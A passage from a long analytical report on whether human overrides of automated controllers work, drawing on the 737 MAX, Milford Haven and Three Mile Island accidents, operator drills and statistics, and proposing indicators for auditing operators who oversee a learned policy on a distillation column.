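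The crew now had to trim by hand, and they reported that this was "not working", according to KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian findings. When a pilot pulls the column to compensate for a badly trimmed stabiliser, aerodynamic forces load the stabiliser's drive screw and make the trim wheel harder to turn. The load grows roughly with the square of the speed, so accelerating from 250 to 350 knots almost doubles it. The crew had not reduced thrust. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, said the excessive speed made manual control extremely difficult, according to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*.

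About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim commands, so someone had probably reconnected the motor. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the nose dropped.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian report, reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, emphasises Boeing's design and assessment, and notes that the guidance issued after the first crash did not prevent a second. It also states that the crew acted "per the procedure". According to AIN (2022), the NTSB rejected that statement because the crew had not properly followed the procedures for unreliable airspeed, a stall warning and a runaway stabiliser. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that "appropriate crew management"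 would have allowed the crew to recover.

The NTSB may be right that recovery was possible. The crew could have used the motor to restore the trim before disconnecting it, and kept the speed low enough to turn the wheel. But the cutout then worked only if the pilots first did several other things while the column was shaking. Aviation Week notes that regulators had required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but not to provide formal training. An override that depends on doing several steps in the right order is not effective if its users have only read about it.

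### Milford Haven: a shutdown that nobody ordered

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled, and the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into pipework not designed for it. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which formed a cloud that exploded about five hours after the storm.

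Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven had the authority to shut the unit down. One of the failures listed in HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* is that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have stopped it. The report also criticises the displays, which gave no overview of the process, and the excessive number of alarms.

Two operators had to handle 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, which left less than five seconds of one operator's time for each alarm. At the pace of the professionals in the pipeline simulator, those alarms would have taken two hours of work.

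The alarm flood explains why nobody rescued the plant at the end. It doesn't explain why the plant was still running after nearly five hours, which probably had more to do with the missing overview. If 50 tonnes an hour flow into a vessel and 20 flow out, 30 must be accumulating, whatever the valve indicator shows. A display comparing the two flows could have revealed the error long before the final alarms. Opening the valve from the control room would not have helped, since the system already showed it as open, but stopping the inflow would have worked even without a diagnosis.

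### Three Mile Island: an override that caused the harm

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators overrode an automatic system within minutes, and the system responded as they intended. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed about 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped.

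About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began replacing the lost water. About two and a half minutes later, the operators stopped one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other.

They did this partly because a light on the panel had gone out, which they took to mean that the relief valve was closed. It showed only that the valve was no longer receiving the electrical command to open. The water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, was also rising, and they had been trained never to let that tank fill completely. They had no direct measurement of the water level in the reactor itself. Water in the reactor was boiling as the pressure fell, and the steam pushed water into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water.

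After 2 hours and 22 minutes, someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, but the damage continued and about half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded in 1979 that if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, the accident would have been a "relatively insignificant incident".

A test of the pump controls would have found nothing wrong. The operators noticed a change, decided quickly and acted, and the pumps responded, but the diagnosis was mistaken. This complicates the case for making overrides easier, because a password or a second person's approval might have delayed this one long enough for someone to question it. In a cockpit, though, the same delay could be fatal. The better remedy is to make operators check a particular measurement before they stop a protective system. Here, the pressure and temperature of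 the coolant would together have shown that it was boiling.

### Where each override broke

| Accident | Link that broke | Question for a plant with a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 2018 | Diagnosing the fault, then acting strongly enough | What does the controller do after an operator corrects it, and does the next operator know? |
| Ethiopian Airlines, 2019 | The aircraft's response | Can operators run the fallback from the worst state in which the controller might leave the plant? |
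| Milford Haven, 1994 | Diagnosing the fault and deciding to stop | Can operators see that something is accumulating, and will they shut down without knowing why? |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Diagnosing the fault | What must operators check before they override something that protects the plant? |

The Ethiopian crash raises the question of whether people can still recover control after switching off the automation. This question would apply to the hypothetical distillation column if the policy had overheated the column for half an hour before the operator switched the policy off. An engineer who tested the fallback only during steady running would miss this problem, just as the cutout switches would have passed a test on an aircraft in trim.

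The Lion Air question applies at shift handover and wherever a controller can resume by itself, for instance when a temporary restriction expires.

### Why accident reports overstate failure

Accident reports cannot show how often overrides fail. If operators needed to override a controller 100 times and succeeded 95 times, but only the five failures led to investigations, the published record would show no successes. The reports are still good evidence that a particular failure can happen, which is enough to disprove an assumption such as Boeing's.

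The successful override on the Lion Air flight that landed safely might never have become public if the same aircraft had not crashed the next morning. The captain of the earlier flight recorded the airspeed, altitude and control-feel warnings in the maintenance log, but left out the shaking column and the cutout switches. His separate safety report mentioned trim "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged that report at about 08:30, two hours after the crash. KNKT considered the earlier flight a serious incident that required its own investigation.

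Cox, a former airline pilot, asked in Fortune (2018) why one crew had coped when the next could not. Part of the answer, according to KNKT, is that the first captain had discussed the replaced sensor with an engineer before departure, while the second crew's recorded conversation included nothing about the earlier faults. The first crew also had a third pilot in the cockpit. Two flights are too few to establish which of these differences mattered most.

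A similar near miss occurred in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling, but they discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes and closed off the leak. The reactor was running at only about 9 per cent of full power, and the core was undamaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse operators' override stopped the leak, but their override of the cooling was a mistake, and few people learned from either because the incident ended well.

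Boeing's records list 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the column-shaking warning activated, including the Lion Air flight that landed but not the one that crashed. Twenty-one returned to the departure airport, five continued, three diverted, and KNKT could not determine what the crew of the remaining flight decided. Crews could evidently handle that warning on aircraft without MCAS. This weakens the explanation that the pilots who crashed were unable to handle a false alarm, though most of these flights involved no override of a controller.

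Hindsight also distorts the evidence, because a reader of the report knows the cause from the start. KNKT lists three ways pilots could have escaped repeated MCAS activations: trim for long enough, use the cutout switches, or stop using electric trim. The last would have worked because each use of electric trim allowed MCAS to start again. But a pilot who had never heard of MCAS would have had to give up the one action that was raising the nose. Similarly, the operators at Three Mile Island had more than a hundred alarms and a light that suggested the stuck valve was closed, so the problem was harder to spot than it looks in hindsight.

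None of the controllers in these accidents was a learned policy. Misleading sensors, poor displays and a fallback that starts from a bad state can defeat an override of either kind of controller, so that evidence probably applies to learned policies too. A learned policy itself would be harder to investigate. KNKT and the NTSB could find in MCAS's design the rule that made it start again after five seconds. If a learned policy behaved that way, no engineer would have written the rule down, and investigators would have to discover the behavior by running the recorded measurements through the same version of the policy, provided the plant had kept both.

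## Testing the override with drills and planted faults

Accident reports leave out most successful overrides, and override logs leave out the errors that operators missed. A direct test can record both because the tester creates the need for an override, knows when it began, and watches the operator's response.

### Card drills at three chemical companies

Bridges and colleagues describe a simple drill run by three companies with sites in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer picked an operator at random, usually with little warning, and handed over an index card describing a critical alarm. The operator had to identify the right response and carry it out within the maximum allowable response time (MART), after which no action could prevent the harm. The tester timed the response and recorded a pass or a failure.

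| Company | Responses tested | Tests of each response | Average times, minutes | MART, minutes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 or 12 | 2.2 to 2.3 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.9 to 6.3 | 15 or 30 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 4.9 to 7.0 | 15 | 0 |

Operators passed all 98 tests and, on average, used less than half the available time for each of the 12 responses. The tests covered both choosing and carrying out a response, so the 10 minutes allotted to the decision alone in the earlier calculation seems longer than operators need for a familiar alarm.

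But the card replaced the first step of an override, noticing that something is wrong. Bridges and colleagues state that the drills did not test whether operators would detect the alarm. The card also gave the MART, so operators knew how long they had. An operator watching the column with the faulty thermometer would have no card, and no alarm until the pressure climbed. The drills are good evidence that operators can respond to an alarm once they know about it, but they don't show whether operators would notice a controller failing without one.

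### What zero failures proves

A record without failures does not show that the chance of failure is zero. If each test has the same probability p of failure, and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure probability were higher than this, a clean record would occur less than one time in 20.

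| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 98 | 3.0% |

To show at this standard that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 0.1, a plant needs 29 passes in a row, or 46 tests in total if one fails. None of the 12 responses was tested nearly enough on its own, since company A's operators performed the most-tested one only 12 times. Bridges and colleagues nevertheless list an average PFD of 0 for each response and accept 0.1 for use in the safety analysis.

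An engineer could defend them by pointing out that layer of protection analysis uses best estimates, not worst cases. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the tests, the average estimate after n passes is 1 / (n + 2). Ten passes give about 8 per cent, which would support a PFD of 0.1 for company C's responses, but company B's five passes give 14 per cent, which is too high. The engineer might also have other evidence, such as good records of real alarms, that justifies assuming lower failure probabilities before the tests.

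Real emergencies are more stressful than drills, so Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the observed error rate. This correction has no effect on a record with no errors unless the engineer doubles the upper bound on the error rate instead. To keep the doubled bound at or below 10 per cent, the original bound must be 5 per cent or less, which takes 59 passes with no failures.

### Adding results together

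All 98 tests together would meet even that stricter standard, but combining them assumes that the different operators and responses are about equally likely to fail. The three sites argue that testing 5 to 10 per cent of the combinations of operator and task may be enough, because results did not vary when one operator handled different alarms or when different operators handled the same alarm.

That argument is weak, because results with no failures can't show whether failures would be equally common everywhere. The times also differed between companies, averaging about 2 minutes at company A and 5 to 7 at the others. Pooling each company's tests separately gives upper bounds of 15 per cent for A, 14 per cent for B and 5 per cent for C. Only company C then has enough tests to support a PFD below 0.1.

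A sample can also be too small. A plant with 20 operators and 12 responses has 240 combinations, and 5 to 10 per cent of those is 12 to 24 tests, fewer than the 29 the plant needs. If a locked valve makes one of the 12 responses impossible, 12 tests drawn at random would miss that response about a third of the time. Even if the plant tested every combination, the overall failure rate would be only 8 per cent if the other responses always worked, which would look acceptable even though one override never worked.

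Pooling drill results is fairer when the same things would make each response fail. For example, closing two similar valves from the same screen after the same training can reasonably be grouped. The sites suggest sorting responses into such groups first, then giving each shift perhaps one or two drills a year on each of the simpler groups. These drills would also reveal locked valves and missing tools. But ten tests of one skilled operator should not count as ten tests of the whole crew. Nor should successful responses to named alarms count as evidence that an operator can catch a learned policy's mistakes.

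### Annual tests for nuclear operators

eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* requires nuclear operators in the United States to pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each training programme, which lasts up to two years, to keep their licences. The standard programme includes practice with a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity, which governs how fast the nuclear reaction grows or dies away. Operators also practise manual control every year, for instance by changing the reactor's power by at least 10 per cent with the control rods in manual. A plant can replace these exercises with an approved programme based on its own analysis of training needs.

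This addresses the loss of practice that automation causes. The column's operators could keep up their skill at controlling steam and reflux the same way.

Even licensed operators fail some of these tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once examined every operator itself during each six-year licence. Its *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) reports that the individual pass rate rose from 83 to 91 per cent through the 1991 fiscal year. In the same document, the NRC ended the requirement for its own examinations because, it said, they largely duplicated the plants' own. In a 1991 pilot, NRC examiners and plant evaluators had graded crews independently and reached the same results.

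Vermont objected to the rule because the NRC's examinations had exposed an unsatisfactory training programme at the Vermont Yankee plant. The NRC replied that its new inspections would have found the problems too. Another comment on the rule revealed that plants had commonly rearranged their crews for the old examinations, grouping together people whose licences were about to expire, so the examiners did not always see a crew that normally worked together.

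Travers (1999), in *Annual Status Report on the Administration of NRC's Requalification Program*, reports that NRC inspectors found no unsatisfactory programmes in 258 evaluations between the 1993 and 1998 fiscal years. They did note repeated test questions, poorly validated tasks and a failure to test every operator. The inspectors rated programmes rather than individual operators, and a satisfactory rating meant only that they had found no major failures and saw no need for the NRC to run its own examinations.

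Individual results can be much worse. King (2019), in *The Northwest's Only Nuclear Plant Racks Up Two 'Green Findings'*, reports that 15 of 51 operators (29 per cent) at the Columbia Generating Station in Washington State failed part of their examinations, as did two of eight crews (25 per cent) in the simulator. The plant retrained and retested them before they returned to the controls. Under NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2025), inspectors record a deficiency if more than 20 per cent of individuals or crews fail.

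The 98 clean drills do not show that chemical operators are better than nuclear operators. The nuclear figure counts anyone who failed any part of the examination, including the written part, and a simulator crew has to interpret the plant's alarms and instruments without a card. A test that some competent people fail is also more informative, because it can show which skills need work. But nuclear operators know when they are being examined and expect something to go wrong.

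### Planting faults on the column

A test of the column's override should begin with a screen that looks normal. Engineers could run the real policy in a simulator and show operators their usual displays. A cheaper method is to replay recorded data with a fault edited in. This can test whether somebody notices the steam valve creeping open, but not whether closing it by hand would bring the pressure down, because a recording can't react to the operator. Either method needs a spare console, because false readings on the working one could cause a real accident.

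Suppose 20 operators each spend an hour at the spare console every two months, on day and night shifts. They know that some sessions contain a fault but not which ones. The plant could divide the year's 120 sessions like this:

| What happens | Sessions | Alarm | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom thermometer reads low and the policy opens the steam valve | 10 | Pressure, late | Close the steam valve by hand |
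| Cooling fails slowly while the policy compensates | 10 | Pressure, late | Shut off the steam |
| Policy sets the reflux too low and the top temperature drifts up | 10 | None | Switch to fallback control |
| Colder liquid arrives and the policy rightly opens the steam valve | 30 | None | Leave the policy alone |
| Ordinary running | 60 | None | Leave the policy alone |

Each fault has to leave evidence that an alert operator could find. With the faulty thermometer, the evidence is a normal temperature reading together with rising pressure and an unusually open valve. The sessions with colder liquid look similar at first. An operator who shut off the steam whenever the valve opened would catch every thermometer fault but would also override the policy needlessly in all 30 of those sessions.

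The tester should score what happens to the simulated column, not whether the operator pressed the button. In the thermometer sessions, an operator who only switches off the policy fails, because the fallback loop uses the same false reading. The tester should also record when the operator opens the pressure trend, asks for help and gives the first command. If most operators open the trend within five minutes but wait another fifteen to act, a new alarm is unlikely to help much.

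The test should also include the plant's ordinary obstacles. If the button needs a supervisor's password, the operator should have to find the supervisor. If operators would normally phone an engineer before stopping the policy, as some did at Yokkaichi, they should make that call during the test, and the engineer should not know the right answer beforehand.

Suppose operators catch 24 of the 30 faults and override the policy in 9 of the 90 sound sessions. The catch rate is 80 per cent and the false override rate is 10 per cent. The true share of missed faults could still be as high as 36 per cent at the 95 per cent standard. The plant should also report each kind of fault separately. If all six misses were thermometer faults, operators caught only four of those ten, and the 80 per cent average would hide the most dangerous weakness.

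### Switching to fallback control on the real column

A simulator test can't prove that the real button works or that the real control loops are ready to take over. The plant also needs a live test, in which an operator switches off the policy while the column is running normally. Engineers should agree beforehand on a pressure at which they will end the test. They should also leave the automatic trip active and have somebody ready to take over the valves.

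Switching to the fallback loop may disturb the column. Suppose the policy has been using 14 tonnes of steam an hour, while the fallback loop still has an old temperature target that requires 20. When the loop takes over, it opens the steam valve to reach that target, and the pressure rises. Engineers can prevent the jump by making the loop's target follow the measured temperature while the policy is in control. The loop will then hold whatever temperature the policy left, which is a poor target if the policy had been overheating the column.

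The tester should record how long the loops take to settle, how far the pressure moves and how much product the plant has to discard. These figures also show how much a needless override disrupts production. Managers can encourage operators to switch to fallback whenever they are in doubt if doing so wastes only ten minutes of product. If it wastes a whole shift's product, operators will hesitate, and the plant should improve the fallback before relying on it.

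A live test should start from a safe, steady state, so it can't cover the conditions in which operators would most need the override. Simulator tests have to cover those, for example by starting the handover after the policy has overheated the column for half an hour. Similarly, under nuclear rules, operators who use a plant's real control panel to simulate an emergency must discuss what they would do but do not have to move the controls.

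### Checklists or tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor might check the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. One is a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has received adequate training. The other is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect errors, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions.

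Checklists are cheap, but they may show compliance without showing that oversight works. It is also hard to make them exhaustive, because an auditor could always add another item about skills, working hours or the design of the job. Empirical tests measure effectiveness directly, but they require expertise in studying people, and their results may not transfer to another setting. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running a test when a checklist does not give a clear enough result.

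That rule would not protect the column. The column has a stop button, and its operators may well have training certificates, so an override that fails when the thermometer is faulty could still clearly pass the checklist. It would be better to use the checklist to find failures that need no experiment, such as a missing stop button, and to decide whether to test based on how much harm the override is supposed to prevent. If the plant's safety analysis relies on operators to prevent a dangerous release, the plant should test them even when the override passes every item on the checklist.

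Transferring results is less of a problem for a plant that tests its own operators on its own controller. The time and work required are a more reasonable objection. The card drills took less than 15 minutes each, including the paperwork, so all 98 needed at most about 25 hours of testers' time. The planted-fault programme would take 120 hours of operators' time a year, and engineers would have to build and maintain the simulator. A plant that trained its policy in a simulator already has much of what it needs, but that simulator may omit the faults that the policy never learned to handle.

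Langer and colleagues also ask how often to repeat a test, and whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger one. If engineers retrain the policy every day, they can't run a full test after each update. The plant could instead replay a fixed set of faults through each new version without an operator, and test with operators again when the policy's visible behaviour changes. If a new version moves the steam valve more slowly in response to the faulty thermometer, for example, the old catch rate may no longer apply.

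### When operators learn the test

Operators who have taken the test may tell the next shift what to expect. NRC inspectors check for this by looking at how often plants repeat test items and how well they keep examinations secret. On the column, engineers could vary the speed and timing of each fault, retire faults that operators have seen, and compare the first crew's results with the last crew's. A catch rate that climbs steadily through the week would suggest that earlier crews have told later ones about the faults.

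Card drills are partly meant to teach operators the answer. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, argues that a response should become second nature, because an operator often won't have time to consult a procedure. This may require one drill per operator per alarm each year, although Bridges allows a plant to switch to another method, such as expert judgement, after a year or two. Switching is riskier when a learned policy runs the column, because operators keep losing manual practice.

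The frequency of planted faults is harder to correct for. Operators would meet one planted fault every four sessions, whereas the real policy might make a serious error once in two years. In the coding experiment, people caught many more silent defects after seeing the results of their earlier work. Frequent planted faults will probably make operators more vigilant in the same way, so the measured catch rate is best treated as an upper limit on the real rate. Operators who miss half the faults when they expect some are unlikely to do better on an ordinary night, but catching nearly all of them doesn't show that they would catch a real one.

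A plant could make the faults rarer, but it would then take longer to get an answer. With a fault in one session out of 20, the column's operators would face six a year, and the plant would need five years to collect 30 results. If the policy only recommends settings, engineers can also occasionally replace a recommendation on the working console with a bad one and block it from reaching the valve if the operator accepts it. This tests operators during their real work, but only on errors they could recognise from the recommendation and the true state of the column. The plant would learn little from it about how they would supervise a policy that moves the valves itself.

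The plant can also separately analyse each operator's first planted fault, which comes before the operator has learned how often to expect one. With 20 operators, this gives only 20 results, so even if every operator caught the fault, the true miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

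## A set of observable indicators of effective override

To judge the column's override, a plant has to read its test results together with its control logs, alarm records, rosters and maintenance orders. A high catch rate on a spare console is of little use if the real controller reopens the valve a minute after the operator closes it, or if a manager reprimands whoever presses the button. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls it an error to accept a takeover button as proof of effective control. Several other 2026 works propose what to measure instead.

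### Published lists, and what a low override rate means

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on software security, comes closest to an audit. It pairs each of seven conditions for effective oversight with an indicator. The indicators include the share of planted faults that reviewers catch, their median review time compared with the time available, their override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate, and how long people take to halt the system in drills.

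Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each decision while approving just as many, whether they disagree less over time, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. They also propose planting known errors and giving a reviewer who misses one a break, different work or retraining.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a standard way to describe AI agents in banks that classifies them by what happens in practice. If an agent's settings require a person to approve every important action but the logs show that people approve reflexively, the agent moves to a more autonomous class. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, would check how often people reject or correct the system's output, why they do so, how long they take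 and what training they have.

All four sources use review time and some measure of disagreement as indicators, and all except Ahn recommend planted errors. They support these choices mostly by argument. Ghanem and Ahn report no experiments, and Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper.

Sources disagree most about very low override rates. Ghanem holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing it. Mitchell and colleagues read falling disagreement between human and machine as a possible sign of acquiescence. *Article 14 — The Human in the Loop*, an online guide to the EU's AI Act, calls the override rate "a diagnostic, not a compliance metric". According to the guide, a low rate can be valid if the system is accurate and the human really reviews its output, and is suspicious only when it comes with high volumes, short reviews and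 a lack of visible reasoning. Ahn adds that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight either.

Counting the controller's errors resolves much of this disagreement. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 decisions, of which ten are wrong. A reviewer with an even chance of catching each error would miss all ten in only one of 1,024 such batches, so zero overrides would be strong evidence that the review is ineffective. But if the column's policy makes a serious error once in two years on average, about 61 per cent of years will contain none, and in those years a perfect operator would have nothing to override. Ghanem's rule works where the controller has made many known errors, but where errors are rare, a count of zero is uninformative and the plant needs to test its operators with planted faults.

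### Ten indicators

An auditor should apply these indicators to one danger at a time.

| Indicator | Record | Bad value | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested switch to fallback control | Control-mode log and pressure trend | No test in the past year, or tests only from steady running | Published, adapted |
| Override stays in force | Log of who or what controls each valve | Controller resumes or cancels the effect without a human decision | New synthesis |
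| Independence of the override path | Equipment diagrams and tests with the controller frozen | One failure can cause the error and defeat the override | Published, adapted |
| Time margin | Timed tests and the maximum allowable response time (MART) | Slowest response exceeds the MART | Published, adapted |
| Alarm load when action was needed | Alarm log around each real or planted fault | More than 10 alarms in ten minutes | Published benchmark, new timing |
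| Catch rate on planted faults | Test results for each kind of fault | More misses than the safety analysis allows | Published |
| Share of overrides later judged right | Reviewers' verdicts | Mostly wrong, or all right while many errors get through | New synthesis |
| Time since each operator ran the process by hand | Control-mode log and roster | More than a year for anyone on shift | Published idea, new measure |
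| Spread across people and shifts | Override log | A few people or one shift make nearly all overrides | New synthesis |
| What follows an override | Work orders, shift notes and interviews | Blame, reversal of sound overrides, or no repair | Published principle, new measure |

The ten-alarm limit is the usual threshold for an alarm flood, and the one-year limit on practice is based on the annual exercises for nuclear operators. Most of the other bad values are judgements that a plant could reasonably adjust.

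### Whether the override changes what the plant does

A test of the switch should measure both how long the policy takes to switch off and how long the fallback loops take to settle. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* makes a similar distinction between the time a person takes to acknowledge a handover and the time to competent control. On the column, the policy may switch off within a second while the fallback loops need 25 minutes to settle. Reporting only the switch-off time, or testing only in calm conditions, can make the override look more effective than it is.

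*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) requires automation to follow people's directions, and cites the 737 MAX as a system that did not. To check this at a plant, an auditor can find out who or what ended each override, and should also measure how much of the correction remained. If an operator closes the steam valve by 20 percentage points and the policy reopens it by 15 within ten minutes, only a quarter of the correction remains, although the log contains a completed override. The pressure trend matters too, because the policy might cancel the effect of the valve change through the reflux.

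An override can also last too long, because a limit stays in force even after the operator has forgotten it. Automatic expiry is compatible with this indicator if the operator can extend the override. Herrmann, who proposed such expiry, wants people to be able to revise an intervention as well as start and end it. An override therefore fails on this indicator when the controller resumes without anyone having chosen that.

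Checking whether an override is independent of the controller starts with a diagram of everything between the operator's decision and the valve. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the equivalent test for software, which is that a reviewer's rejection has to change what the system can do next. Technicians can also freeze the computer that runs the policy and see whether the override button still works. Diagrams can mislead when parts that look separate share a cause of failure. For example, two thermometers from different makers may both read low if they sit in the same fouled pocket.

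The operator's judgement may share a weakness with the controller as well. Ghanem offers a way to measure this, devised for programs that check other programs' code but meant to apply to human reviewers too:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the controller's own errors ÷ miss rate on errors planted independently

Suppose operators miss 60 per cent of the policy's real errors when engineers replay them, but only 20 per cent of the faults the engineers invented. The ratio of the two miss rates is 3, so the invented faults make the operators look much better at catching real errors than they are. One likely reason is that the policy's real errors come from false readings that the operators also see. The true ratio may be even higher, because engineers can replay only the errors that someone eventually discovered.

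### Whether operators have time and recognise the fault

The time margin is what remains of the MART after detection, decision and response. Ghanem compares the median review time with the time available, but the median can be within the limit even when some operators are too slow. If ten operators take 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 17, 22, 25 and 30 minutes against a MART of 20, the median is 13 minutes, yet three of them are too late. Using the slowest time avoids this problem but leaves out operators who never respond, so the margin can look comfortable even when most operators missed the fault.

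The analyst measures alarm load by counting the alarms in the ten minutes after action became necessary. A plant can lower the count by suppressing alarms, and a fault that triggers none will always score well. A plant can also overload its operators in the name of better supervision, for example by making them confirm every move the policy proposes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that safety is greatest when the system refers only some of its actions to a person. This result comes from a model rather than a study of people, but it's a good reason not to count confirmations as evidence of control.

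The catch rate is the most direct of the ten indicators and one of the easiest to inflate. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, it varied so widely between tasks that a plant could get almost any figure by choosing which faults to test. Somebody outside the production team should choose the faults, and the plant should report the false override rate alongside the catch rate.

Reviewers of real overrides have to judge separately whether the override was reasonable given what the operator could see, and whether it turned out better than the policy's action would have. A simulator can help with the second judgement by running the policy's proposed action. Teegavarapu and colleagues set a useful precedent by scoring people's corrections to a robot, but their figures are not a suitable target for a plant, because managers could push the share of good overrides to 100 per cent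 by discouraging every doubtful one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where people agreed with the system, and asking for a reason for agreement as well as disagreement. Column operators can't write down a reason every minute, but reviewers can sample the decisions that operators left unchanged.

The plant should record when each operator last practised manual control, because an average would hide a night-shift operator who hasn't touched the valves for four years. Ten quiet minutes in manual would satisfy a rule that only requires recent practice, so the plant should require a task, such as holding the column steady through a change in feed. Ghanem would measure how many planted faults people catch unaided, which is better evidence of skill than a date but takes more work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*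 (2026) argues that employers should require structured practice without the system and not leave it to individuals' good intentions.

### Whether people use their authority

*I3L* (2026), a paper on robot learning, shows how to compare operators from a log. It counts a takeover each time control passes to a human and divides each operator's time in control by the total recorded time. At a plant, a large difference between shifts might mean night operators are afraid to intervene or can't reach the supervisor who knows the password.

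Differences in skill can produce the same pattern. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped, while experienced participants waited longer and stepped in when they noticed inefficiency or failure. Chance can also produce the pattern when there are few overrides. If a column has two overrides in a year and each is equally likely to come from either of two shifts, both will come from the same shift half the time.

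How managers respond to one override affects whether anyone attempts another. Under *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, effective oversight depends partly on whether an institution is willing to accept the negative consequences of an override. Ahn says that organisations must not penalise supervisors for disagreeing with a system, and Mitchell and colleagues would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. An auditor can measure whether these principles are followed by checking, after each override, whether a manager reversed it, whether the operator had to defend it, and whether engineers fixed the problem that led to it.

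Written records won't include a sarcastic remark at shift handover, so the auditor should also interview operators in confidence. Some reversals are correct, and some changes described as repairs only remove the operator's access to the controls. The auditor therefore needs to read the follow-up alongside the reviewers' verdict.

### What the log has to record

Most of these figures require a log that records more than mode changes. Robot developers have thought about this more than most because they train robots on people's corrections. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) recommends that records separate the periods before, during and after human control, and include the trigger, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. If a robot misses a mug but finishes the job after a person corrects it, the attempt still counts as assisted. The paper also warns that fewer interventions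 do not necessarily mean improvement if failures increase.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) adds a record of what the system's rules allowed, which would show whether a safety limit had changed the policy's command before the operator acted. Ahn's incident record includes the version of the rules in force and separate times for detecting a problem, blocking the action and reaching a safe state. A hypothetical entry for the column could combine these fields.

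| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controller version | 4.2 |
| Proposed action | Open steam valve to 78% |
| Action allowed by fixed limits | Open steam valve to 70% |
| Action executed | Close steam valve to 30% by hand |
| Who intervened | Operator 14, night shift |
| When | Alarm 02:14, command 02:23, pressure safe 02:31 |
| Why | Pressure rising while temperature looks normal |
| Return of control | Operator 14, 05:40 |
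| Outcome | No trip; six tonnes of product discarded |
| Later verdict | Right; bottom thermometer read 8°C low |
| Follow-up | Thermometer replaced after four days; no complaint |

Operators should record their reason for an override before anyone knows the verdict on it, because otherwise they will tend to write a reason that fits the verdict. The log should also keep recording what the policy proposes during the override, so that reviewers can compare those proposals with what the operator did. The comparison becomes less useful after a few minutes, because the policy is then responding to conditions that the operator created.

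Gao and colleagues distinguish bad outcomes, such as a robot dropping a cup, from bad records, such as data spoiled by a frozen camera. If the column's thermometer was faulty, a note saying so keeps a later reviewer from using its reading to condemn the override. The plant also needs to save a random sample of ordinary decisions, because a log of overrides contains none of the errors that operators missed.

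Collecting these indicators amounts to surveillance of the operators. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. For example, an operator whose bonus depended on a high number of overrides would have a reason to override the controller unnecessarily. Giving auditors coded identities instead of operators' names and keeping the data out of performance appraisals would reduce both risks.

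### Why the weakest link should decide

For an override to work, the operator has to notice, diagnose, decide and act, and then the plant has to respond. The chance that all five steps succeed can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, whether or not the steps are independent. If four steps succeed 99 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, the average success rate is 81 per cent, but the override works at most one time in ten.

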